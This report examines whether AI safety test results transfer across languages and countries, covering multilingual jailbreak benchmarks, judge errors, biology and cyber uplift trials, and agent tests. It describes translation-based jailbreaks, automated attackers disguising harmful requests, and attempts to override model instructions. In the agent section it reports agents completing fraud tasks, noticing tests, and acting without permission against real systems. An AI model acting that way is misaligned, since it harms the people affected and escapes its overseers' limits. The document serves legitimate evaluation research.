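A shared testing team has much more to do if models that refuse a harmful request in English answer it in Hindi or Swahili. In 2023, researchers found that models often did. Yue Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages, and found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with little training text. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into such languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) calls MultiJail a canonical benchmark, and MultiJail's results encouraged the belief that models are safest in English. Four 2026 studies, including *ROK-FORTRESS*, show that whether English is safest depends on the model, the harm and how testers wrote the prompts.

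### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by every member of the Network except the United States. Singapore's institute led it. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Most of the work took place before February 2025, so both models are old. They appear in the published results only as Model A and Model B.

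On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. English did slightly better than most other languages, but every language came within about 10 to 15% of English.

The gap was much larger for jailbreaks, which in this test were mostly attempts to make a model break its instructions, such as to keep a password secret. Japan's institute found that these attempts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other model 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. South Korea's institute counted 98 cases in which an attempt worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English.

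Such prompts made up 36% of the full set, so a 37-point gap on them alone would lower an average over all prompts by about 13 points. The average is therefore a poor guide for any particular buyer. If the ministry's chatbot could look up patients' records, resistance to these attempts would matter more to the ministry than it did in the test average.

On privacy, the share of acceptable answers was about 8% lower in English than in the best other language for Model A, and about 14% lower for Model B. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the best of several languages may have scored highest partly by luck.

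Some differences between languages were small but could still matter to a user. In 21 of 496 cases, Canada's annotator found the English answer acceptable and the Farsi one unacceptable, usually because the Farsi one, though generally sound, contained an unsafe detail. When a user asked how to deal with a neighbour who made unlicensed firearms, the model advised them in English to avoid contact and report it to the authorities, but in Farsi it recommended talking to the neighbour.

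The models didn't always answer in the language of the prompt, either. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. A safe answer in English is of little use to a patient who reads only Chinese, and it is weak evidence about what the model would have written in Cantonese.

The Canadian team also found prompts that were harmless under local law. One of them, meant to test for copyright violations, concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The team judged answers by the law that applies to Cantonese speakers in Canada, where copyright in Eliot's work expired on 1 January 2016. Refusing to reproduce the poem would have protected nobody's rights, but a grader who applied the law of a country with longer copyright would have marked the refusal as correct. Even a perfect translation doesn't solve this problem, because the same request can be legal in one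 country and illegal in another.

### Separating the causes of a failure

A model may give more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English because it is bad at Swahili, because most models are, or because a translator garbled a few prompts. A single failure rate can't distinguish these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

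Their candidates were GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They ran most of the models at several settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, which gave 61 configurations of 16 models. Each configuration answered all of MultiJail's prompts ten times in ten languages, for about 1.9 million answers (315 × 10 × 10 × 61). The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

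$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give probabilities closer to 100%. The table explains the other terms, with invented values for one model and one prompt.

| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model behaves in general | 1.5 | 1.5 |
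| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| γ | How much harder the language is for models generally | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond all that | 0 | 0.5 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of a safe answer** | | **88%** | **73%** |

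In English, the model's ability exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2.0 (1.5 + 0.5), and σ(2.0) is 88%. In Swahili, the margin is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 73%. Half of the lost margin (0.5) comes from τ, so somebody should check how the prompt reads in Swahili. The ministry could avoid the 0.3 from δ by buying a model that is better at Swahili, but the 0.2 from γ would affect any model it bought.

The values of γ and τ aren't unique without added assumptions. Raising γ for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by the same amount would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved much the same in every language, kept τ close to zero for those prompts, and used a fitting method that favours small τ for the rest. These choices partly determine how much of a gap is attributed to the language and how much to particular prompts.

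GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as older research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. On average, the Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The 22 configurations are a few models at several settings each, so they are weaker evidence than 22 separate models would be.

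Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand Bengali and found that only 2.2% of Grok's answers reflected incomprehension. Even after they corrected for this, English remained 6 to 9 percentage points worse than every language with little training text.

A second benchmark, XSafety, gave a similar count, with 22 of 53 configurations failing most in English. But eight GPT configurations were new to this group and eight Grok ones were no longer in it, so whether a model is worst in English also depends on the prompts. Both benchmarks consist of translations from English, and a request written in English may be more persuasive in English. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because the translators of the two benchmarks used different methods. A stronger check would be to write prompts in Bengali and translate them into English.

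Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, which is surprising because Cohere For AI's primer and Gaikwad's small probe both treat poor translation as a serious weakness. Still, native speakers who rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali found 40 poor or unintelligible. One severe mistranslation turned a phrase about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. Six such errors were among the prompts with the most extreme τ, and a ministry could remove them by having a native speaker read the prompts before the test.

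Native speakers examined 30 of the well-translated prompts with extreme τ and found cultural mismatches in 12, such as references to the FBI or American Social Security numbers. The sample is small, and the extreme τ values of the other 18 remain unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less consistent in languages with little training text. The same prompt was more likely to get a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. This is a problem for the Network's joint test because its published results came from a single run per language, and the Network had checked consistency in only a few of the languages.

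One result favours countries that want to rely on foreign tests. When Zhang and colleagues left a whole language out of the data, their equation could still predict which answers in that language would be safe. Given a random safe answer and a random unsafe one, it assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe about 87.5% of the time. An importing country could use such predictions to guess which models and prompts are riskiest in a language that nobody has tested. But this measure depends only on how the predictions rank the answers, so it doesn't show whether 2% or 10% of them would be unsafe.

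### Harms that translation leaves out

MultiJail can include only harms found in its English source material. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead looked for harms country by country. In South Korea, for example, criminals try to steal the large lump-sum deposits that some tenants pay landlords under a system called *jeonse*.

The benchmark has 5,500 cases, 550 for each of ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. For each country, 450 cases are attacks in its main language. Half of the types of harm, such as election disinformation, are the same for every country, and the rest are specific to the country. A language model with web search proposed the country-specific types, and two native speakers chose among them. An automated attacker then disguised each harmful request until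 it got past one of three other models.

The remaining 100 cases per country are ordinary requests in which the user is about to make a cultural mistake. For example, a user in Turkey might ask for help with a long plan that includes throwing bread away, which many people there consider disrespectful.

Choi and colleagues report three measures:

- **The attack success rate** is the share of attacks that draw an unsafe answer, including partial or indirect help.
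- **The neutral-safe rate** is the share of attacks that draw an irrelevant or incoherent answer. Any attack that falls under neither of these rates drew a proper refusal.
- **The cultural sensitivity rate** is the share of relevant answers to the ordinary requests in which the model notices the mistake.

The table gives averages over the ten countries for some of the largest models, all of which predate Opus 5.

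| Model | Attack success rate | Cultural sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Every attack in the benchmark had already worked on another model, so GPT-5.4's score doesn't mean that almost half of all harmful requests get through. Those models came from OpenAI and Google, so the attacks may work particularly well on GPT and Gemini models and make them look worse relative to Claude. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of attacks may affect models differently.

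Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural mistakes but gave unsafe answers to 43.4% of attacks. A single safety score would not have shown both results.

Models also often miss mistakes that they can recognise when asked directly. When Choi and colleagues asked directly about cultural points, the models recognised 83.2% of them on average, compared with 49.9% when the same points were details in a larger request. Grok 4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. Similarly, a chatbot might pass a test of medical knowledge by explaining the danger of the toxic fever remedy, yet overlook that danger when a mother mentions the remedy while asking how to get her baby to sleep.

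Attacks involving country-specific harms succeeded only slightly more often than those involving shared harms (45.3% compared with 44.2%). Choi and colleagues point out that even the shared harms included local details, such as the names of banks, so this comparison probably understates the difference. Still, the result suggests that these models handle an unfamiliar local harm about as well as a familiar one. That would reduce the need to repeat all the tests locally, but only after someone local had identified the harms to test.

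### Why the countries can't be ranked

The average attack success rate was 34.5% for American prompts, 52.8% for Korean ones and 57.0% for Emirati ones. Choi and colleagues describe this as a geographic disparity. Because the prompts differed between countries, these figures don't show that models are less safe in the Emirates than in the United States.

If the automated attacker found better disguises in Arabic, the Emirati score would rise even if the models' safeguards were just as good in Arabic. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the average β may differ between countries, and nobody has measured by how much. MultiJail avoids this problem by using the same prompts in every language, but that prevents it from including country-specific harms such as jeonse fraud. XL-SafetyBench also pairs each country with only one language, so a high Korean score could come from the language, the subject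 matter or the strength of the attacks.

Within each country, all the models faced the same prompts, so a Korean buyer can compare them more safely. Some models also vary much more between countries than others. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of American attacks and 48.2% of Spanish ones, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went only from 0.4% to 1.3%. Harder Spanish prompts may account for part of Grok's increase, but Claude faced those prompts too. From the American results, a buyer could reasonably have concluded that Grok 4.20 was nearly as safe as Claude, which would have been badly wrong in Spain.

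### Refusing and failing to understand

A model can't explain how to commit a crime in a language it barely understands. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built for particular countries, and some of these owed their low attack success rates to confusion. Two Indian models show the difference:

| Model | Attack success rate | Irrelevant or incoherent | Proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
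| Param2-17B | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2-17B properly refused about one attack in 32, although it looks safer to a buyer who reads only the first column. A later version that understood Hindi better might give more unsafe answers unless its safety training also improved. Of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant answers than refusals. A government that prefers a domestic model because of its low attack success rate should therefore also ask for the neutral-safe rate.

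The large international models in this benchmark had neutral-safe rates close to zero, so failure to understand doesn't explain their scores. It may have mattered more in the Network's joint test, where French annotators found answers that counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the instruction.

### Korean language and Korean settings

None of these tests can separate the effects of a country's language from those of its circumstances. Lee and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, varied the two independently. They used 1,235 tasks concerning threats to national security and public safety. Of these, 670 involved particular people, places or institutions, and each was written in four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in both English and Korean. For example, a military site in the United States became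 a comparable site in South Korea. The other 565 tasks had no local references, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

Lee and colleagues scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100 instead of counting unsafe answers. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored higher the more of the requested harmful information they contained, with extra weight for the most dangerous parts. Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

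This is the opposite of what researchers found in 2023. One possible reason is that experts had refined the attacks in English, against mostly American models, and the attacks lost some of their persuasive force in translation. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the disguises and asking for the harmful information in a sentence or two.

| | Harm score with disguised attacks | Share of plain requests the model complied with |
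|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 4.0 points lower in Korean | 4.5 points lower in Korean |
| Open-source models | 13.7 points lower in Korean | 6.0 points higher in Korean |

The columns use different measures, so only their directions are comparable. The closed models, including Claude and GPT models, were more cautious in Korean than in English, whether or not the attacks were disguised. The open-source models looked safer in Korean when the attacks were disguised, but they complied more often in Korean than in English when the requests were plain, which is consistent with the older research. A government planning to download an open model could have wrongly concluded from the disguised attacks alone that the model was safer in Korean.

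Some models were also more cautious with harmless requests in Korean. Each harmful prompt in the benchmark has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords, and some models refused the harmless ones up to about twice as often in Korean. A health chatbot that did this would score well on safety while refusing to tell a parent how much paracetamol is too much. Greater caution only partly explains the safer results in Korean. Even when Lee and colleagues counted only the disguised attacks that a model had answered, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful content in Korean.

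For two Korean models, the effect of the language also depended on the setting. Switching K-EXAONE to Korean reduced its harm score by 7.7 points more in American settings than in Korean ones. Testers who translated the prompts but left them set in America would therefore overestimate how much safer the model is for people asking in Korean about Korea. The other 12 models showed no statistically significant difference of this kind after correction for the number of models tested.

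Other Korean benchmarks have produced results that conflict with this one's. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, in which prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations. They attribute the difference to CAGE's broader range of harms, its use of AI to write prompts and its simpler scoring. Differences in method may also explain Korea's high attack success rate in XL-SafetyBench, since attacks may work best in the language in which they were refined. Choi and colleagues' attacker worked on Korean prompts directly, while Lee and colleagues' experts refined many of theirs in English first.

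That can't be the full explanation, because the Network's testers also translated attacks from English, and those worked better in Korean and Japanese. But the models were older, and most of the attacks were attempts to override a model's instructions, not requests for dangerous information.

### How much of the gap comes from the judge

Nobody can read 1.9 million answers, so researchers use LLM judges for most of the grading. If a judge is less accurate in some languages than in others, a study can show a difference in how models behave across languages when there is none, or miss a real one.

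In the Network's joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, and at most 5% in English and three other languages. These figures may include disagreements over whether an answer was a refusal, which don't affect a safety rate. France's annotators and the judge disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the datasets but agreed about whether answers were acceptable in 97% of all cases.

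Japan's institute reported acceptability separately for 400 answers from each model, and the errors there were serious:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) |

The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. It still ranked the two models correctly, so a ministry could have used it to choose between them. But unless the ministry corrected the rate using a hand-checked sample, it would have expected about half as many bad answers from Model 1 as people found. Vij and colleagues report that the judge and people disagreed most often when a model gave a warning and then harmful help, because the judge often accepted the warning as enough.

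In other languages, some of the judge's errors made models look worse. It marked some safe Swahili answers as unsafe. It also rejected a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an English story with the same plot and a hero called Caleb. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the overall rate may look accurate even when many individual labels are wrong.

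The human standard is uncertain too. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly about several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. In Japan's part of the exercise, annotators could see which model had written an answer and the judge's decision. If that influenced them, the judge and an independent reader would have disagreed even more often.

Later studies used stronger judges but didn't eliminate the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human evaluators on 93% to 97% of answers, but native speakers checked the answers in only three of the languages, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for most of the others. Choi and colleagues used the same judge on disguised attacks and found 82.9% agreement with native speakers from seven countries. Lee and colleagues tested 2,024 three-judge panels. The panel that did best on the original English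 tasks had an F1 score of 88 out of 100 on those tasks, but only 75 on the fully Korean versions. The researchers chose another panel that scored between 78 and 86 on all four versions of the tasks.

### Which gap each study measures

The four studies seem to contradict each other partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | Translations of the same prompts, on two older open-weight models | English slightly better on average, much better against attempts to override instructions, worse on privacy |
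| Zhang and colleagues | Translations of the same prompts, on 61 configurations | The least safe language depends on the model family |
| Choi and colleagues | Different local prompts for each country | Models differ greatly within a country, but countries aren't comparable |
| Lee and colleagues | The same harmful aims with language and setting varied separately | Most models safer in Korean, but open-source ones less safe when the request is plain |

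Two opposing effects would explain much of this. A model with less safety training in a language is likely to refuse less often. But it may also be worse at interpreting the request, write a less useful answer, or treat the language itself as a sign of danger, and any of these would reduce the harm. English is safest only if the drop in refusals outweighs these limits, which can vary between models. It can also change when a developer improves a model, because better Telugu would make its harmful answers in Telugu more useful.

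An importing government therefore can't add a fixed margin for its own language to the failure rate from an English test, because the margin would be too small for some models, and others already fail most often in English. The evidence suggests that foreign results are more informative about some models than others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's attack success rate stayed between 0.4% and 9.1% in all ten countries, even though the prompts varied, so a small bridging test might be enough to confirm that it is safe in another language. Grok 4.20's rate ranged from 3.1% to 48.2%, so a buyer with only the American figure would need a much larger local test.

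Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language that any of the four studies tested. A ministry serving Yoruba speakers could use the results to choose which models to examine first, but it would still have to measure how often they give unsafe answers in Yoruba.

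## Do tests of dangerous capabilities hold in other countries?

The same dangerous capability may do more harm in some countries than in others. Supporters of foreign testing can point out that some hazards seem to depend little on language, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software that every country uses, even if the model's answers vary between Hindi and English. But that ability may add much more to what attackers can already do in one country than in another, and hospitals in some countries may lose far more from an attack.

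### Capability, uplift and harm

Capability is what a model can do under the conditions of a test. Uplift is how much the model adds to what a particular person could do without it. Harm is the resulting damage, which depends on both the attacker and the victims' defences. Developers don't always distinguish between these terms. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvements from one model version to the next, which don't measure what a person gains.

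A simple formula separates the local parts from the rest. The extra harm that a model causes in a year is roughly

$$\Delta H = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,(1 - d)\,L$$

The table explains the terms, with invented numbers for criminals who try to break into clinics' computers.

| Term | Meaning | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| p₀ | Chance of success without the model | 30% | 5% |
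| p₁ | Chance of success with the model | 40% | 30% |
| d | Share of break-ins that the clinic contains before they do damage | 90% | 50% |
| L | Loss from each uncontained break-in | 1 | 1 |
| **Extra harm** | | **10** | **125** |

Criminals using the model succeed more often in country A, but the model does over 12 times as much extra harm in country B, where criminals could do little without it and clinics contain a smaller share of break-ins. A capability test gives evidence only about p₁, and it usually shows what skilled testers can achieve with the model. The formula leaves out people who attack only because the model exists, and it assumes that defences work equally well whether attacks are planned with or without AI.

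The attacker and the victim may live in different countries. Someone in Boston can attack a clinic in Lima, and a virus made in one country can spread to another. In these cases, p₀ and p₁ depend on the attacker's skills, language and equipment, while d and L depend on the victim's defences. An importing government that studied uplift only among its own residents would therefore miss much of the danger.

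### Why "it can" holds better than "it can't"

Capability results should transfer best of the three, because capability depends on the model's weights, tools and settings, which can be identical in two countries. If testers in London watch a model complete a dangerous task, a government elsewhere can accept that the model is able to do it. Even if the model fails at the same task in Spanish, an attacker in Lima can write in English or use a translator.

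A model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a success, since the testers may not have got the best out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that useful technical knowledge is spread over literature in many languages, so a test in English alone may understate what a model can produce. If a method appears mainly in Russian journals, for example, a question in Russian might draw out an answer that the English version doesn't.

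The Forum is an industry body set up by frontier developers, who have an interest in shaping how governments test their models. But they also have some reason to play down the limits of tests they already run, which makes this admission more credible. The brief doesn't measure how much English tests understate biological or cyber capability, so an importer can't correct a foreign score by a fixed amount.

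Safeguards can also hide a capability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, worked with UK AISI to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. For comparison, the testers ran American closed models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the most those models could do. Results with safeguards off should hold across languages better than results with them on, because refusals vary with language. But testing with safeguards off overstates what an ordinary user gets from the public version, if its safeguards work.

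### Uplift needs a local baseline

To measure uplift, researchers must know what people could do without the model. The Forum wants this baseline to cover people's resources, expertise, time and tools, and proposes a separate web-search baseline for each target language. Good tutorials may be easy to find in English but scarce in Amharic. The model might then help an Amharic speaker more than an English speaker, because the Amharic speaker has fewer other sources, or help them less, because it writes worse in Amharic. Researchers can't tell from the English result which effect is larger.

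The risk from a model's answer also depends on how easily an attacker can get materials. The Forum points out that an answer that poses little risk in one country may meaningfully help an attacker in another that has weak controls on biological materials. Suppose a model explains something that any trained biologist knows. The explanation may not help an attacker who can't get the materials for the next step because suppliers check every customer. But in a country where suppliers check nobody, that knowledge may have been the only thing the attacker lacked.

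### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind of uplift. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

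All the participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

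The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). So few people in either group succeeded that the result doesn't show AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With the success rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

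After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made no difference or reduced the chance of success. People with AI also got further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The evidence favours a modest benefit over none, at least for these people and these models.

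The participants in Hong and colleagues' study had at most two weeks of experience in the main techniques. Trained biologists might gain more from the model, because they could recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they would already know the information it provides. The researchers found no sign that earlier experience changed the benefit, but they could check this only for one task and among novices.

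The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. It didn't measure whether AI helps people obtain these, which might be the hardest part for a real attacker, so its results provide no evidence about the Forum's concern over weakly controlled materials. Participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

Search access is harder to adjust for. All the participants read English well, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% succeeded with the internet alone and 68.8% with AI, a ratio of about 1.2. Suppose that only 30% would succeed with the internet alone in another language. If AI raised this to 60%, the ratio would be 2. If the model worked poorly in that language and raised it only to 33%, the ratio would be 1.1. The Boston trial is compatible with either outcome.

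Later models may be more useful than those in the trial. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so the available help changed partway through, and both models are now old. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Opus 5 as able to help people who have basic training make known weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design.

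A government would probably learn more per dollar by checking how easily someone can buy controlled materials within the country than by running its own version of the trial, and it could rely on foreign institutes for the rest. Work on the original trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared the following February, developers were selling newer models. A local version would also need experts who know both biology and the local language. The Forum warns that export controls may restrict who can see the test material, and that using translators and annotation services creates more chances for it to leak.

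### Hacking tasks in Japanese and Korean

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has directly tested whether language affects a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Vij and colleagues described the safeguards part of its February 2025 exercise. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also describes a part on hacking skill, which the UK led. Japan and South Korea translated the tests so that members could see whether Mistral Large was worse at hacking in another language.

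One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles. The model attempted each puzzle ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 attempts, and Japan compared results in Japanese and English. A second benchmark, which France had developed, added 130,000 attempts at shorter prompts. The published account reports lessons about method, such as the time members saved by agreeing on prompts and software in advance, but it gives no cyber scores for any language. An importing government therefore can't learn from it whether hacking skill falls in Korean or in less widely used languages such as Khmer.

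Running Cybench again with current models would probably not show whether their performance differs between the two languages. Slides published by Japan AISI describe the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. A model could get almost full marks in both languages and still perform better in one than the other on harder tasks.

The Network's next exercise tested hacking skill without varying the language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open models on Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode. They varied the prompts, the tools and how randomly the models chose their words. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any of these changes, so moving from benchmark puzzles to a real government network could easily affect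 it even more.

Even on the puzzles, the scores may have been too low. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, and stronger models would probably have found a way round the faults. But the faults give importers another reason to treat a failed attack as weak evidence that the model couldn't have succeeded.

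### A puzzle and a ministry's network

A hacking puzzle has a built-in solution, and usually nobody is defending it. A ministry's network may include servers that stopped receiving security updates years ago and a patient-records program from a local company that no foreign tester has seen. The old servers may be easier to attack than the puzzle, because their weaknesses are already public. The local program may be harder, because the model has read little about it, or easier, because no security expert has examined it. A score on the puzzles can't show whether the network as a whole is easier or harder to attack.

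A defender also affects how many times an attacker can try. In the Network's exercise, one model solved 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into the ministry's network on each attempt. If staff block the attacker after three attempts, the overall chance of a break-in is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), but if they take ten attempts to notice, it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This assumes the attempts are independent, which exaggerates the second figure if the model keeps making the same mistake. Still, the ministry's monitoring can matter as much as a large difference between models.

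Refusing to buy a dangerous model offers little protection, since criminals can use it anyway. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once someone has downloaded such a model, its developer can't withdraw it or enforce a filter on it. So when foreign testers report that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, the ministry can roughly estimate when anyone may be able to download a model that can do the same. Four to seven months may be enough to replace the worst of the ministry's old servers, but only if someone there reads the report and has the budget to replace them.

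### Agents on other people's systems

Tests of autonomy measure what an agent can do by itself and whether it will respect limits. The results on what it can do should transfer to other countries, like results for other capabilities, but its respect for limits is a behaviour and may change with the surroundings.

Seah and colleagues gave two models tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or leaking sensitive information. People judged whether each agent had acted safely. Depending on the language, one model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other about 14% to 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only one of the models did better in English, and no language was consistently safer across task types.

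With 156 tasks per language, chance could shift a pass rate by about eight percentage points either way. The differences between languages are probably too large to be due entirely to chance, but mistranslated tools and differences between annotators may account for part of them. An agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task, which happened about 30% of the time in English. An agent could therefore score badly in Telugu because it is worse at completing tasks in that language, without being more willing to commit fraud.

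The tools in these tests only simulated sending money or messages, and some agents noticed. One went through the steps of applying for an American Social Security number under a false identity, while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. An agent that notices a test can become more reckless because it treats nothing as real, or more careful because it suspects that someone is watching. An importer therefore doesn't know whether the result overstates or understates the danger.

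An agent on a foreign public system gets different cues about what it may access than it does in a developer's test. In the test, an English instruction may list the computers it can use. On a government portal, the notice that a page is for staff only may be in Amharic, or may not exist because the office never expected software to find the page. An agent that reliably obeys clear limits could still enter that page. The agent may also be working for a user on another continent, so the government that owns the portal may have no contract with the developer and no control over the agent's instructions.

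Misbehaviour in tests is more informative than good behaviour. The UK institute's nineteen cases of agents acting without permission during evaluations, some of them against real systems, show that testers' limits can fail, which is a warning to every government. Good behaviour in the same tests would be much weaker evidence that agents would behave well on an old benefits portal in another language.

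A government could get closer by copying its own portal, filling the copy with invented records and giving agents ordinary tasks to do on it. Kenya has already produced related local material, writing ten fraud tasks and their tools for the Network's exercise. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that Kenya ran the models itself. A government that writes the tasks but can't run them would need outside help to test each new agent.

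### What an importer can accept

The claim that these hazards are the same everywhere is mostly right about capability and mostly wrong about harm. Uplift transfers between attackers with similar skills, equipment and sources of help, wherever they live. Applied to the statements a government is likely to find in a foreign report, this gives the following:

| Foreign finding | Can an importer accept it? | Facts it still needs |
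|---|---|---|
| The model completed a dangerous task | Yes, for the same version, tools and settings | Whether local systems or laboratories are exposed to that task |
| The model failed at the task | Provisionally | Which languages, tools and number of attempts the testers tried |
| The model gave novices little help | Only for similar people, equipment, searches and models | Who might attack the country, and how easily they can get materials |
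| An attack would do limited damage | No | Security updates, monitoring, backups and hospital capacity at home |
| The agent stayed within its limits | As a reason to try it, not to trust it | How it behaves on a copy of local systems |

Little in the last column concerns the health ministry's chatbot. The findings on weapons and hacking are more useful to the people who license laboratories and maintain hospital computers than to the official choosing a vendor. But if the ministry gives the chatbot access to patient records or lets it act on other systems, the chatbot would become a new target for attackers, and the ministry would need to know how well its staff could detect and stop an attack.

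## Do results hold for other users and institutions?

The official choosing a vendor mostly needs to know whether a chatbot that does well in tests will also do well when patients use it. Health care researchers have studied several systems both on their own and with people using them. The advice often remained fairly good when people used the systems, but they acted on much less of it than the test scores would suggest.

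### Patients with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study by an Oxford team, provides the clearest comparison. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

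The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

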